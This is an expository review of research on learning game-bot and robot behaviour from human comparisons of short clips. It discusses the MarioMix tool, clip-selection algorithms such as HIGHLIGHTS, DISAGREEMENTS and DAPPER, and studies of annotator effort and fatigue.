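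*LEMUR* (2026) tests style more directly, though on a simulated running robot. One person preferred fast running and another preferred calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of clips in under 30 minutes. Training on the first person's answers produced long, bounding strides, and training on the second person's produced a low, crouched gait. Learning from both people at once produced a set of policies in a single run, so comparisons might also provide a range of behaviours for others to choose from. As in the backflip experiment, the people comparing clips were researchers on the project.

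Fewer than half of the preference-learning methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their inventors, according to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). Synthetic labels, which a program generates from the task's reward, may be a fair substitute where the goal is clear. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human and synthetic labels on seven sets of simulated robot data and reports average scores of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic ones. But synthetic labels can't reflect preferences that the reward leaves out. In the ranking paper's own study, eight participants often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards.

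*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) applies a method with no reward model to two *Minecraft* bots that can already follow many instructions. Each bot turns its instruction into a list of numbers. The method collects about 100 runs, separates the good from the bad, and adjusts only that list to make the good runs more likely. The bot itself doesn't change, so it keeps its other skills, and a studio could store one short list for each behaviour.

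Across 17 tasks, performance rose by an average of 72% for one bot and 82% for the other. These averages exaggerate the typical gain. The median improvement for one of the bots was 34%, and its average includes a task that counts as a 517% improvement because the success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%. The labels came mostly from the game's own reward. Zhao and colleagues note that the bot must sometimes succeed before tuning starts, or there are no good runs to learn from.

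Models can make the comparisons too. *VLP* (2025) trains a model to choose between two videos of a robot, given a written instruction, and uses its choices to train the robot. Ma and colleagues used models in a similar way to rank their *Gran Turismo* agents, and did not allow ties. The designer no longer has to watch hundreds of clips, but again faces the problem of putting a style into words.

### When to select and when to train

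| | Selecting a finished policy | Training from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 10 unaided comparisons per level segment, with eleven policies | 50 for a dot's path, 200 to 1,300 for styles of movement, 5,500 for some Atari games |
| Waiting time | Almost none, once an expert has computed the repertoire | About an hour to a day in these experiments |
| New behaviour | Only new sequences of existing policies | Possible, if the agent stumbles on it or someone demonstrates it |
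| Exploiting the reward | Possible while the expert computes the policies, but the designer can see the result | Possible throughout training, especially if people stop answering |

Exploitation is a more serious risk when clip comparisons are used to train an agent, because the agent keeps searching for behaviour that scores well under an imperfect model of the designer's preferences. A MarioMix policy may also exploit the expert's reward, but it finishes training before the designer sees the clip, so it does not learn to exploit her judgement.

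Selection is the better choice when the designer needs a bot the same day and one in the repertoire is close enough. It also suits a designer who is still deciding what she wants, since she can change her choice with one click. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) uses a bank of pre-trained policies to adapt agents to people because this avoids the computation needed for further training.

Training makes more sense when the behaviour is missing from the repertoire, or when the designer will use the same bot many times. The MarioMix developers spent 13 to 20 minutes on each level, and their choices applied only to that level. If an hour of comparisons produced a cautious bot that could play any level, training would save human time from the fourth or fifth level onwards. The one-hour figure comes from the backflip experiment, though, and nobody has measured how long the comparisons would take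 for a *Super Mario Bros.* playstyle.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), seven volunteers compared reward functions by watching videos of the policies each one produced, and their choices guided the next reward functions. Viewers can misjudge even a trained policy. One volunteer judged the speed of a group of simulated robots by how quickly a single robot left the picture. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward function that a person has written and uses comparisons to correct it where the agent exploits it. For example, if an expert's "cautious" reward made Mario stand at the starting point, the designer's choices could correct this without teaching him caution from scratch.

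She could also pick the closest policy in MarioMix and train it further with comparisons. That policy could already play, so her first clips would be worth judging. But it would still respond only to the two nearest enemies, so it could not learn to hold back because a third turtle was coming, however many clips she compared.

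## Experiments on what people can judge from a short clip

To pick a finished policy or train a new one, the designer has to judge from a few seconds of play whether a bot behaves as she wants. How well people judge this depends on the length of the clip, the moments it shows and the clip it is compared with.

### How long a clip has to be

Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a comparison. People needed a while just to understand what was happening in shorter clips, but beyond a certain length, the time to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clip in that range.

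They also found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. These invented numbers show why a middle length can then make the best use of a person's time:

| Clip length | Time to answer | Information gained | Information per second of the person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 s | 1 unit | 0.33 |
| 1.5 s | 4 s | 2 units | 0.50 |
| 6 s | 16 s | 4 units | 0.25 |

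In the simulated robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons than short clips to get the same results, and people compared the clips nearly as fast as still images. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

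Clips of one to two seconds were probably too short for *Q\*bert*, in which a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its cubes. A viewer who sees only a couple of hops can hardly tell whether the character is working through the remaining cubes or wandering. The researchers suggest that confusing clips may explain why the agent trained on human answers failed.

The two developers who tested MarioMix found even 2.5-second clips too short and settled on clips of about 5.2 seconds. They probably needed the extra time because they were looking for a playstyle, which meant recognising a habit, whereas a contractor who knows that a robot should run forward can see almost immediately which of two robots is doing it better. If Mario meets an enemy every two seconds or so, a 2.5-second clip shows one encounter, while a 5.2-second clip shows two or three, enough for a pattern to start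 to appear. However, two people's preference is weak evidence, and the number of segments also influenced it.

MarioMix could offer both longer clips and finer control by letting each policy play on for a few seconds past the end of the segment. A designer using ten segments could then still see enough of each policy's style.

### Which moments to show

A longer clip doesn't help if nothing happens in it. On an empty stretch of ground, a policy that avoids enemies and one that attacks them may look identical. Amir and Amir (2018) likewise note in *HIGHLIGHTS* that an hour of footage of a self-driving car stuck in traffic reveals little about how it drives, and that a viewer may lose focus before anything important happens. Their algorithm picks out the moments when the agent's choice of action matters most.

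It relies on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst actions available there:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Suppose Mario stands at the edge of a gap. Jumping has a Q-value of 10 and walking forward has a Q-value of −40, so the state has an importance of 50. On flat ground, running has a Q-value of 10 and waiting has a Q-value of 9, so the importance is only 1.

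The program ran each agent through 50 simulated games and calculated the importance of every state the agent reached. It kept a running list of the five most important states and saved a 40-state clip around each one, with about 30 states before the decision and ten after it. After saving a state, it ignored the next 50 so that the clips wouldn't overlap.

This can produce five nearly identical clips, for example if every important moment is a jump over a gap. In a second version, the program compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This way, a less important but different scene can stay in the summary.

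Amir and Amir tested both versions with agents that played *Ms. Pac-Man* at different levels of skill. Participants watched summaries of the agents' play and chose an agent to play on their behalf. They were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips or clips from the beginning of play. The more varied summaries improved their choices further. How well people can judge a bot from clips therefore depends partly on how the clips are selected.

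This experiment tested people's ability to judge an agent's skill. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the agents had received different amounts of training. It also describes a similar study in which people saw critical moments from two *Pong* policies, one trained for much longer than the other. It says such studies dealt mainly with how proficient an agent seemed and whether people should trust it.

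MarioMix could calculate importance with little extra work, because its game model and state values together give the Q-values. But the formula is a poor guide to style. It ignores choices between options that are about equally good, such as whether to turn back for a coin, and those choices often show a bot's style. It also uses the bot's own estimates, so if the bot hasn't learned that an enemy is dangerous, the program will treat meeting that enemy as unimportant and leave out the clip the designer most needs to see.

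Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. Mario has ten, and one of them may be terrible almost anywhere. A later version subtracts the second-best Q-value from the best instead. This version can miss important moments, because if a jump and a quick jump both clear a gap, the difference is close to zero even though every other action is fatal.

### Showing where two bots part ways

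Even if the best clips of each bot are chosen, the bots may still be hard to compare when the clips are chosen separately. Two competent bots will often find the same moments important and do the same thing in them, so their summaries will look alike even if they play differently elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) therefore developed DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that searches for situations where two bots would act differently.

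One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every state, the program also looks up the action the second agent would take. If the actions differ, the program lets the second agent play alone from there for a few steps, records the result, and rewinds to the disagreement. The second agent then follows the leader until they next disagree. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

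Most disagreements are trivial. For example, two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks each disagreement by how far apart the two agents end up:

importance = |V(last state of the leader) − V(last state of the other agent)|.

To compute V, the program rescales each agent's estimates of how good a state is to run from 0 to 1, then adds the two agents' estimates together. It then removes clips that overlap too much and shows the top five. Both agents appear on screen together, so the viewer can watch them separate.

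For comparing playstyles, this ranking has a serious flaw. Consider two invented disagreements between a cautious Mario and a fast one:

| | Value of cautious Mario's last state, according to the cautious and fast policies | Value of fast Mario's last state, according to the cautious and fast policies | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fast Mario lands in front of an enemy | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 1.0 |
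| The cautious Mario waits while the fast one runs ahead | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 0 |

In the first row, both policies rate the fast Mario's position as bad. In the second, each policy rates its own result much higher than the other's, and the two differences cancel out. The formula therefore scores mistakes higher than differences in taste, although the second clip would be more useful to a designer choosing between the two styles. Adding up how much higher each policy rates its own result would give the second row a high score.

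Amitai and Amir first tested whether people could tell which of two agents was better. Their 74 participants, recruited online, compared three agents that played *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, one with limited vision averaged 55,000, and a less trained one averaged 50,000. The design was split evenly between HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS summaries, and each participant saw only one kind. Participants could pause and replay the videos, and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

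People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to identify the better agent, even when it scored twice as many points as the other. Some thought the expert was indecisive, which the researchers attribute to a single clip of the frog leaping back and forth between logs. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs, including the two weaker agents with similar scores (p = 0.018). However, the two groups reported similar confidence in their answers, so a designer who feels sure about a clip could still be misjudging it.

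The experiment doesn't show that the choice of moments caused the improvement. DISAGREEMENTS also showed both agents on one screen in the same situation, and its viewers saw two summaries of both agents, while the other group saw one summary of each. Starting both clips from the same position may have helped as much as the algorithm. MarioMix could start its clips this way without any measure of importance.

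A second experiment came closer to comparing playstyles. Forty-five people watched cars on a simulated motorway and judged which of two cars had more of a certain trait. One car had been rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from nearby vehicles, and a third for driving fast in the right-hand lane. Each participant saw both kinds of summary.

DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in one of the two comparisons, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show the distance-keeping car only in the right-hand lane, which made it look as though it preferred that lane. DISAGREEMENTS had a similar problem in the other comparison. Its clips showed the clear-lane car with no traffic ahead, so the car drove fast and seemed less concerned about distance. Most participants found the two methods equally useful.

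In both cases, people mistook the effects of the situation for the driver's character. A Mario who runs because there are no enemies nearby looks just like one who runs because he is reckless. To tell them apart, the designer needs at least one clip that shows him near an enemy, and preferably more.

### Which pairs people can tell apart

Even a well-chosen clip can be hard to judge if the one beside it is equally good or bad. Training from comparisons often produces such pairs, because the clips come from one policy that changes gradually. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several copies of their reward model disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. A person may be unable to choose between two clips even when the choice would be informative for the reward model.

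Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, measured when people can decide, using a simulated four-legged robot. Their measure, called discriminability, compares how far each clip is from the behaviour the person wants. If a behaviour has n features, each scaled from 0 to 1, its distance from the ideal is

d = (|f₁ − f₁*| + … + |fₙ − fₙ*|) / √n,

where f is the robot's value for a feature and f* is the ideal value. The discriminability of a pair is the difference between the two distances.

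For example, suppose the ideal robot keeps its body level and 45 cm high. The height scale runs from 25 to 65 cm and the tilt scale from −10 to 10 degrees.

| Robot | Height | Tilt | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 cm | 0° | (0.2 + 0) / √2 = 0.14 |
| B | 37 cm | 0° | (0.2 + 0) / √2 = 0.14 |
| C | 29 cm | 4° | (0.4 + 0.2) / √2 = 0.42 |

A and C have a discriminability of 0.28. A and B have a discriminability of zero, even though A visibly stands much taller. Choosing between them is difficult because A is too tall and B is too low by the same amount. The designer who wants a moderately cautious Mario will face the same difficulty when choosing between one who is too timid and one who is too bold.

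Five people each compared the same 105 pairs of clips, which showed robots with different heights and tilts. A reference video of the ideal behaviour stayed at the top of the screen, and they could choose the left clip, the right clip or "can't decide". Each answer took about seven seconds. When discriminability was low, they chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When it was above 0.4, all five always picked a clip. The clip they picked was the one closer to the ideal more than 80% of the time at every level of discriminability, and every time when discriminability was above 0.3.

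Some of the apparent errors may have been differences in taste, since participants could weigh height and tilt as they liked, while the measure gives them equal weight. In other respects, the test was easier than a designer's task, because a designer has no reference video of the bot she wants and has to compare both clips with an idea that may change as she watches.

The full DAPPER method tries to produce pairs that people can judge. After each set of ten answers, it updates the reward model and trains a new policy from scratch, so that the new policy is less likely to resemble the old ones. It then pairs the new policy with earlier ones. A second network, trained on which pairs people could decide, predicts whether a new pair will be easy. The program favours easy pairs and also rewards the new policy for being easy to distinguish from the others:

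total reward = 0.4 × predicted preference + 0.6 × predicted discriminability.

Kadokawa and colleagues tested the training with a program that answered according to the ideal features and declared a tie when discriminability fell below a threshold. They based the thresholds, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, on the questionnaire. At the strictest setting, DAPPER needed the fewest answers. Without the reward for being distinguishable, it needed more than three times as many. Methods that compared clips from one policy failed to reach the target within 2,000 answers. DAPPER generally needed about a tenth as many answers as earlier methods, but still hundreds.

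These savings are less certain with real people, because the simulated annotator used the researchers' own measure of discriminability to decide when to call a tie. The target behaviours also had at most six features. A playstyle could easily involve more, and more features tended to require more answers.

MarioMix already compares different policies, and its eleven hand-written rewards should make many of them easy to tell apart. But it can't calculate discriminability, because it has no estimate of what the designer wants. The designer's comparisons may get harder each time she presses "more", because the candidates become more alike. Confusing them does little harm by then.

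Vision-language models also do better with easier pairs. In a small test, Kadokawa and colleagues gave GPT-5, now an older model, three still frames from each three-second video and the same reference behaviour. On DAPPER's pairs, 84.7% of its choices were correct and 23.6% of pairs ended without a choice. On pairs from a single policy, the figures were 61.9% and 46.9%. The researchers scored the answers against the robot's target features, so unlike the *Gran Turismo* experiment, the test doesn't measure how often the model agrees with people. Still frames can show the robot's height and tilt, but three of them could easily miss the moment when Mario hesitates.

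### What viewers respond to

People don't always judge a clip by how well the bot is doing its job. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses comparisons to learn a correction to a reward somebody has already written. Five volunteers gave 400 answers to help train a simulated robot arm to open a window. They watched two clips side by side, with each clip's total reward shown above it, and were asked to avoid ties.

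The researchers show one pair in which the clip with the higher reward lost, and report that most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in comparisons of this kind. They attribute this to the fact that an efficient movement can look clumsy or indirect. They give no counts, so it is unclear how often this happened. But the volunteers could see the scores and still chose based on what the clips showed, which suggests that how a movement looks makes a strong impression.

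Judging a clip by how the movement looks can help or hurt training. In one robot task, Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright. The resulting agent did much better than one trained on synthetic labels, apparently because good posture was a useful step towards walking. But a movement that looks awkward may be the start of a successful one. In the robot-arm experiments, a clip covered only 50 steps of a 500-step attempt, so a viewer might reject an awkward reach that would eventually open the window.

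In a 2026 poster, *What makes gameplay videos enjoyable to watch?*, Zheng, Chou and colleagues isolated the effect of style more carefully. They used four trained agents that played a variant of *Flappy Bird*, in which the player flies between pipes at the top and bottom of the screen. One agent swooped up and down and approached the pipes at high speed. Another kept well away from them, and the other two skimmed just below the upper pipes or just above the lower ones. Each of the 80 participants watched one clip of each agent, all with the same number of collisions, and rated how enjoyable each clip was to watch.

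The ratings differed reliably between agents. People liked the swooping agent best, followed by the one that kept its distance, the top-skimmer and the bottom-skimmer. The differences were small, from about 0.05 to 0.29 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.29 would mean that a random rating of the preferred style would be higher than a random rating of the other about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if style made no difference.

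So people notice how a bot plays even when the results are the same, which is encouraging for a tool based on clips. However, the bot people most enjoy watching may not be the one that fits their needs. The designer's nervous beginner should probably keep well away from danger, like the second-placed agent, but the designer could pick a more daring bot because it is more fun to watch. A tool can reduce this risk by asking "Which of these plays like the tester you need?" instead of "Which do you prefer?"

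### What stays outside the clip

These experiments suggest that clips are good at showing a bot's manner if they include situations where the manner matters. They are much worse at showing rare events. Suppose a policy makes Mario run into an enemy once a minute on average, at unpredictable moments. A 5.2-second clip has about an 8% chance of showing this. Watching the finished bot play a 26-second level once gives about a 35% chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the designer would have to watch for three minutes, or about 35 clips.

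Plans are also hard to judge, because a short clip may not show how they turn out. A Mario who stops to collect every coin looks thorough in a clip, but he may run out of time before finishing the level. Replaying the clip wouldn't reveal this, because each pause looks reasonable and the problem is the total time they take. A clip that ends with Mario in mid-air also looks the same whether he then lands on a platform or falls into a gap.

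Viewers can't see some qualities of behaviour, however long the clip is. In their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for using too much force because viewers couldn't see how much the motors applied. In a game, the designer may not be able to tell whether Mario waits because an enemy is near or because his policy happens to make him wait on that kind of terrain.

Choosing clips more carefully can help the designer see rare events. A program could run each policy many times and show her any clip in which Mario died, along with an ordinary one. It could also print a line under each clip, such as "finished 41 of 50 runs", to summarise what the clip doesn't show. Some volunteers preferred the lower-scoring robot clips, which suggests that she could use such a number and still judge the playstyle for herself.

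## Measurements of effort and fatigue

Longer clips, extra starting positions and clips of failures would help the designer judge a bot, but they would give her more to watch. Whether picking clips spares people fatigue therefore depends on how much watching and deciding they can do before they tire. The MarioMix study didn't measure this, so the evidence has to come from other tools in which people judge one candidate after another.

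### The short sessions of interactive evolution

Researchers who use evolutionary search to fit designs to a person's taste noticed fatigue early, because the person has to judge every generation. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on such systems, whose uses included making pictures and music and setting hearing aids. It reports that fatigue usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations. Evolutionary searches that score candidates with a formula usually run for hundreds of generations, according to *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* (Quiroz, Louis and colleagues).

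Each generation also has to be small, often only 10 or 20 candidates. Screen space limits the number of pictures, and memory limits the number of sounds or films that play one after another. Both limits can apply to clips of a game bot. The *Super Mario Bros.* evolution tool shows nine animations at once, but few people could follow nine Marios closely. If the designer watched them one at a time for five seconds each, 20 generations would take 15 minutes, and she would have to remember the first animation when she reached the ninth.

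One remedy is to let people answer before a clip ends. The Japanese version of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) describes GenJam, a program that improvises jazz. Listeners press a "good" or "bad" button while the music plays, because rating a melody only after hearing all of it takes too long and tires them. This saves time but brings back the timing problem of critique.

Whether picking saves effort also depends on what the person could do without it. In an experiment Takagi describes, people lit a computer-generated figure to create a given impression. They either adjusted three lights by hand or guided an evolutionary program. The program helped people with little or no experience of lighting, but made no significant difference to experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could produce it quickly by hand. MarioMix's intended users are like the first group,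 because they can't write reward functions. An engineer who can write them might find it less tiring to change a number in the reward, even with a long wait for the new policy.

### Fewer picks, but nearly as much to look at

Quiroz and colleagues tried to get more out of each decision. Their program keeps a population of 100 candidates and shows the user nine. She picks her favourite, b, and the program scores every other candidate i, including the 91 she hasn't seen, by how similar it is to b:

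score(i) = M − D(b, i),

where D counts the positions in which the two candidates' codes differ, and M is the largest possible difference. For example, if her favourite has the code 11010, a candidate with the code 11000 differs in one position out of five and scores 4. The program then breeds the next generation using these scores.

Quiroz and colleagues report that this cuts the user's evaluations from 200 to 20. But their experiment used a program in place of a human user. The candidates were strings of 100 zeros and ones, and the program always picked the string with the most ones. After 20 picks, the best string had 70 ones on average. An ordinary interactive search with ten candidates per generation did about as well, but its simulated user had to evaluate all ten in every generation.

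The tenfold cut in answers reduces viewing by only 10%. A user who picks from nine candidates 20 times sees 180 of them, compared with 200 in the ordinary search. The number of answers may matter more when the candidates are pictures, which a person can take in at a glance. Watching is much of the work when comparing clips, so the designer might hardly notice the difference.

A simulated user also never gets tired. The search did better when the program showed 12 or 18 candidates instead of nine, but Quiroz and colleagues acknowledge that a real person might then give up after a few generations. They imitated inconsistent answers by adding random errors to the number of ones that the simulated user perceived. The result fell from 70 ones to about 64 when the errors had a standard deviation of 2, and to about 61 when it was 5. The best of nine random strings has about 57 ones, so even the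 smaller errors removed roughly half of the progress. If tired people make mistakes like these, answers late in a long session are less useful than early ones.

Waiting longer between picks can make each pick more useful. When the program bred five generations between picks instead of one, 20 picks produced a string with about 76 ones. A tool could therefore ask less often and compute more between questions, whereas MarioMix is designed to remove the wait altogether.

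Some evidence from human users suggests that pairs are easier to judge than larger sets. Quiroz and colleagues describe a study of hearing-aid fitting in which users compared two settings at a time. The users needed about as many generations as with an ordinary interactive search, but they preferred the paired version because it made comparing easier.

Suga, Ogata and Sugano used a similar shortcut for interaction with a robot in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation* (2008). Users rated only representative candidates, and the program estimated their ratings for the rest. The researchers report that users stayed interested but that their preferences changed easily during the interaction. This is a risk for any program that applies one answer to many unseen candidates, because the answer may soon be out of date.

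### Why people give less feedback over time

People who train an agent by marking its behaviour good or bad tend to give less feedback as a session goes on, and less of it is positive. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report both trends in their survey of interactive reinforcement learning and attribute them to fatigue. But some of the studies they cite suggest other causes. In one, people gave more positive feedback when they noticed the agent improving. In another, they gave less once the agent began doing what they wanted. In a third, they stopped critiquing the agent once it had learned the task.

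A person may stop because the bot is doing well rather than because she is tired. To tell which, researchers would have to ask about her workload, or repeat some early questions late in the session and check whether her answers had become less consistent.

Fatigue may also look different when people compare clips. If the designer loses interest while giving critique, she can stop pressing the buttons. But if she has to choose between two clips before the tool continues, she may keep clicking without watching properly. The number of answers would then stay the same while their quality fell, which would be harder for the tool's makers to notice.

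The survey also lists ways to keep people engaged. Researchers have improved the quantity and quality of feedback by adding game-like elements. In one comparison, people found action advice less frustrating than critique because it had an immediate effect on the agent. MarioMix's "more" button may have a similar advantage, since pressing it brings up a new clip straight away.

### Forty-one comparisons in half an hour

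*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) found that comparing pairs of videos was much harder work than two other ways of stating preferences. The study asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a robot should behave when it fetches things in a kitchen. The participants were 45 years old on average and had limited use of their arms. On a standard scale of independence, they scored an average of 48 out of 91 on the physical part and almost the maximum on the cognitive part.

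Participants watched recorded videos of the robot from the user's viewpoint and from above. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify the user. Each participant used all three methods in a randomised order.

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven contexts | 4 min 10 s |
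| Free comments | Watched the task in phases and said or typed what they thought | 6 min 16 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 comparisons |

At this rate, each comparison took about 44 seconds, and all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. The researchers set the 30-minute limit to prevent extreme fatigue, so the study doesn't show how long people could have continued.

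Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard survey that covers a task's mental, physical and time demands and the person's own performance, effort and frustration. Pairwise comparison had a higher average workload score than free comments on every scale. Free comments also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and performance, although they took two minutes longer. Shankar and colleagues chart the scores without stating the averages, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

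Comments scored slightly worse than the questionnaire on effort and frustration. The researchers attribute this to one participant who gave comments straight after the pairwise comparisons and was still severely fatigued. Without this participant, comments scored better on both scales, but a ranking that depends on one of ten people can't show that commenting is easier than filling in a questionnaire. The participant's fatigue does suggest that the effects of pairwise comparisons can last into the next task.

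The 44 seconds are about ten times the three to five seconds that contractors took per answer in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Longer videos are one likely reason. The contractors watched clips of one or two seconds, but a robot takes much longer to cross a kitchen, especially at its slowest setting. The question was also harder, because it is easier to see which of two simulated robots moves forward faster than to imagine which real one would feel more comfortable beside your wheelchair. Pressing a button can also be hard work for someone with paralysis.

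Shankar and colleagues don't report separately how long participants spent watching the videos and giving their answers, but watching probably took most of the time. Participants' physical abilities varied widely, yet the number of comparisons they completed varied by only about two. If answering had taken most of the time, the totals should have differed more. Developers of game tools can't change how quickly a user moves, but they could probably save time by shortening the clips.

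The study also used comparisons in the most demanding way, by asking about all 153 pairs of 18 options. Shankar and colleagues chose this method because people's preferences can be circular, so that someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. If preferences had been consistent, 17 comparisons would have been enough to find each person's favourite. At 44 seconds each, these would have taken about 12 minutes, still roughly twice as long as the comments and three times as long as the questionnaire.

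The questionnaire had an advantage because the robot had only three settings, each with a few levels. If participants set all three in each of the seven contexts, they made 21 choices at about 12 seconds each. A choice among three levels gives up to 1.6 bits of information, while a choice between two videos gives 1 bit. The questionnaire could therefore collect information almost six times as fast.

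MarioMix could use the same shortcut. Its rewards vary only four traits, so four short questions could narrow down the policies before the designer watched any clips. Clips would still help the designer decide how strong each trait should be because, as Shankar and colleagues point out, people mean different things by words like "slow".

Their study provides less evidence about the quality of the results. A language model turned participants' comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the user. Participants reviewed these rules and mostly agreed that the rules suited them. But the researchers did not compare the resulting behaviour with what the questionnaire or the pairwise comparisons would have produced, so the less tiring method may have been less accurate.

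### Comparing groups of clips

If watching clips in pairs takes too long, a tool can let people judge several clips with one answer. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that sorts clips into groups of similar behaviour and displays the groups in a circular chart. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and chooses the group that is closer to what she wants.

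The program turns her answer into several pairwise preferences, using each clip at least once. For example, comparing a group of eight clips with a group of five produces eight pairs. The researchers also tried all 40 possible pairs, but the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried this interface and an ordinary pairwise one. After half an hour of training on both tools, they used each one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. With each tool, they gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds, and the program retrained for about two minutes after each round.

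| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences collected in 21 minutes | Fewer | 86.7% more on average |
| Share of preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Rated easier to use | Yes | No |
| Rated more efficient and useful | No | Yes |

Groups produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant. If the two tools were equally good, groups would win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

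The number of preferences is also a poor measure of human work. In a separate demonstration, the researchers taught a simulated robot a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or about one every two seconds, including the time they spent exploring the chart. This rate was possible only because each answer counted as several preferences. Errors multiply in the same way, so one careless choice between groups can produce eight wrong preferences.

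Participants' comments suggest that the two tools are demanding in different ways. One person called the pairwise tool slightly boring and repetitive. The participant who trained the best robot found the pairwise tool less mentally demanding than the groupwise tool, though the groupwise tool had let them make more comparisons and choose better videos. Nine of the ten participants felt they had more control with the groupwise tool.

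Kompatscher and colleagues conclude that their interface needs focused, well-trained users. They asked about ease of use, efficiency and usefulness, but did not measure fatigue. Twenty-one minutes of short rounds may also be too little for fatigue to show. Groups would be excessive for the designer with eleven policies, but they might be worth the mental effort with a thousand, when unaided comparisons would take more than an hour per level segment.

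### Comparing schedules instead of clips

Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023), in *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about pairwise questions. Their system, pref-MCTS, chooses the next step for agents that pursue several goals at once, and learns from comparisons which schedules the user prefers. They report from a user study that the system is not burdensome and that people can use it in real time.

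But comparing schedules takes much less effort than comparing clips. The method describes each schedule by a short list of results, such as when each task is finished. In the paper's example, a household robot can finish the dishes by 9:30 and the vacuuming by 10:30, or the vacuuming by 9:45 and the dishes by 10:15. Someone who needs the dishes for breakfast can choose the first schedule at a glance, without watching the robot work. The finding therefore supports pairwise questions as a low-effort format, but it provides little evidence about the effort of watching pairs of clips.

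A game tool could borrow the idea by asking the designer, before showing any clips, to choose between a bot that finishes in 40 seconds with no hits and one that finishes in 22 seconds with two. She would then watch clips only of the policies with suitable results. She couldn't tell from these numbers whether Mario looks hesitant or confident, so she would still need clips for the final choice.

Users of pref-MCTS can also stop early. In each round, the system produces some schedules, the user answers a batch of questions, and the system updates its model of the user's preferences. The rounds continue until the questions run out or the user is satisfied. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that too many rounds could burden users and that some people may prefer to answer more questions at once.

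### What drives the effort

The assistive-robot study and the scheduling study disagree about pairwise comparison largely because they used it for very different amounts of work. The time each comparison takes also matters. The 50 unaided comparisons for a five-segment MarioMix bot would take just over three minutes at four seconds each, but 37 minutes at 44 seconds each. A developer who wants to prevent fatigue should therefore consider the length of the clips as well as the number of choices.

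Asking fewer questions can also make each one harder. The groupwise tool collected more preferences in the same time, but its users had to explore a chart and keep whole groups of clips in mind. The questions in MarioMix are simpler, although they may still be harder than those the contractors answered. To decide whether Mario moves like a nervous beginner, the designer has to imagine another person playing, much as the participants with paralysis had to imagine the robot beside them.

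The effect of waiting is less certain, because none of these studies compared the same questions with and without pauses. In the groupwise experiment, people rested for about two minutes after every three minutes of work, whereas MarioMix users get breaks only if they choose to take them.

Being able to stop may matter more than speed. The two developers who tested MarioMix worked for 40 to 60 minutes, longer than the limit in the assistive-robot study, and still described the procedure as entertaining. They could accept a policy and stop whenever they liked, whereas the participants with paralysis had to keep answering questions that somebody else had chosen. This could explain why the two groups' experiences differed, but so could the participants' physical condition, the subject of the videos, or chance, since only two people tried MarioMix.

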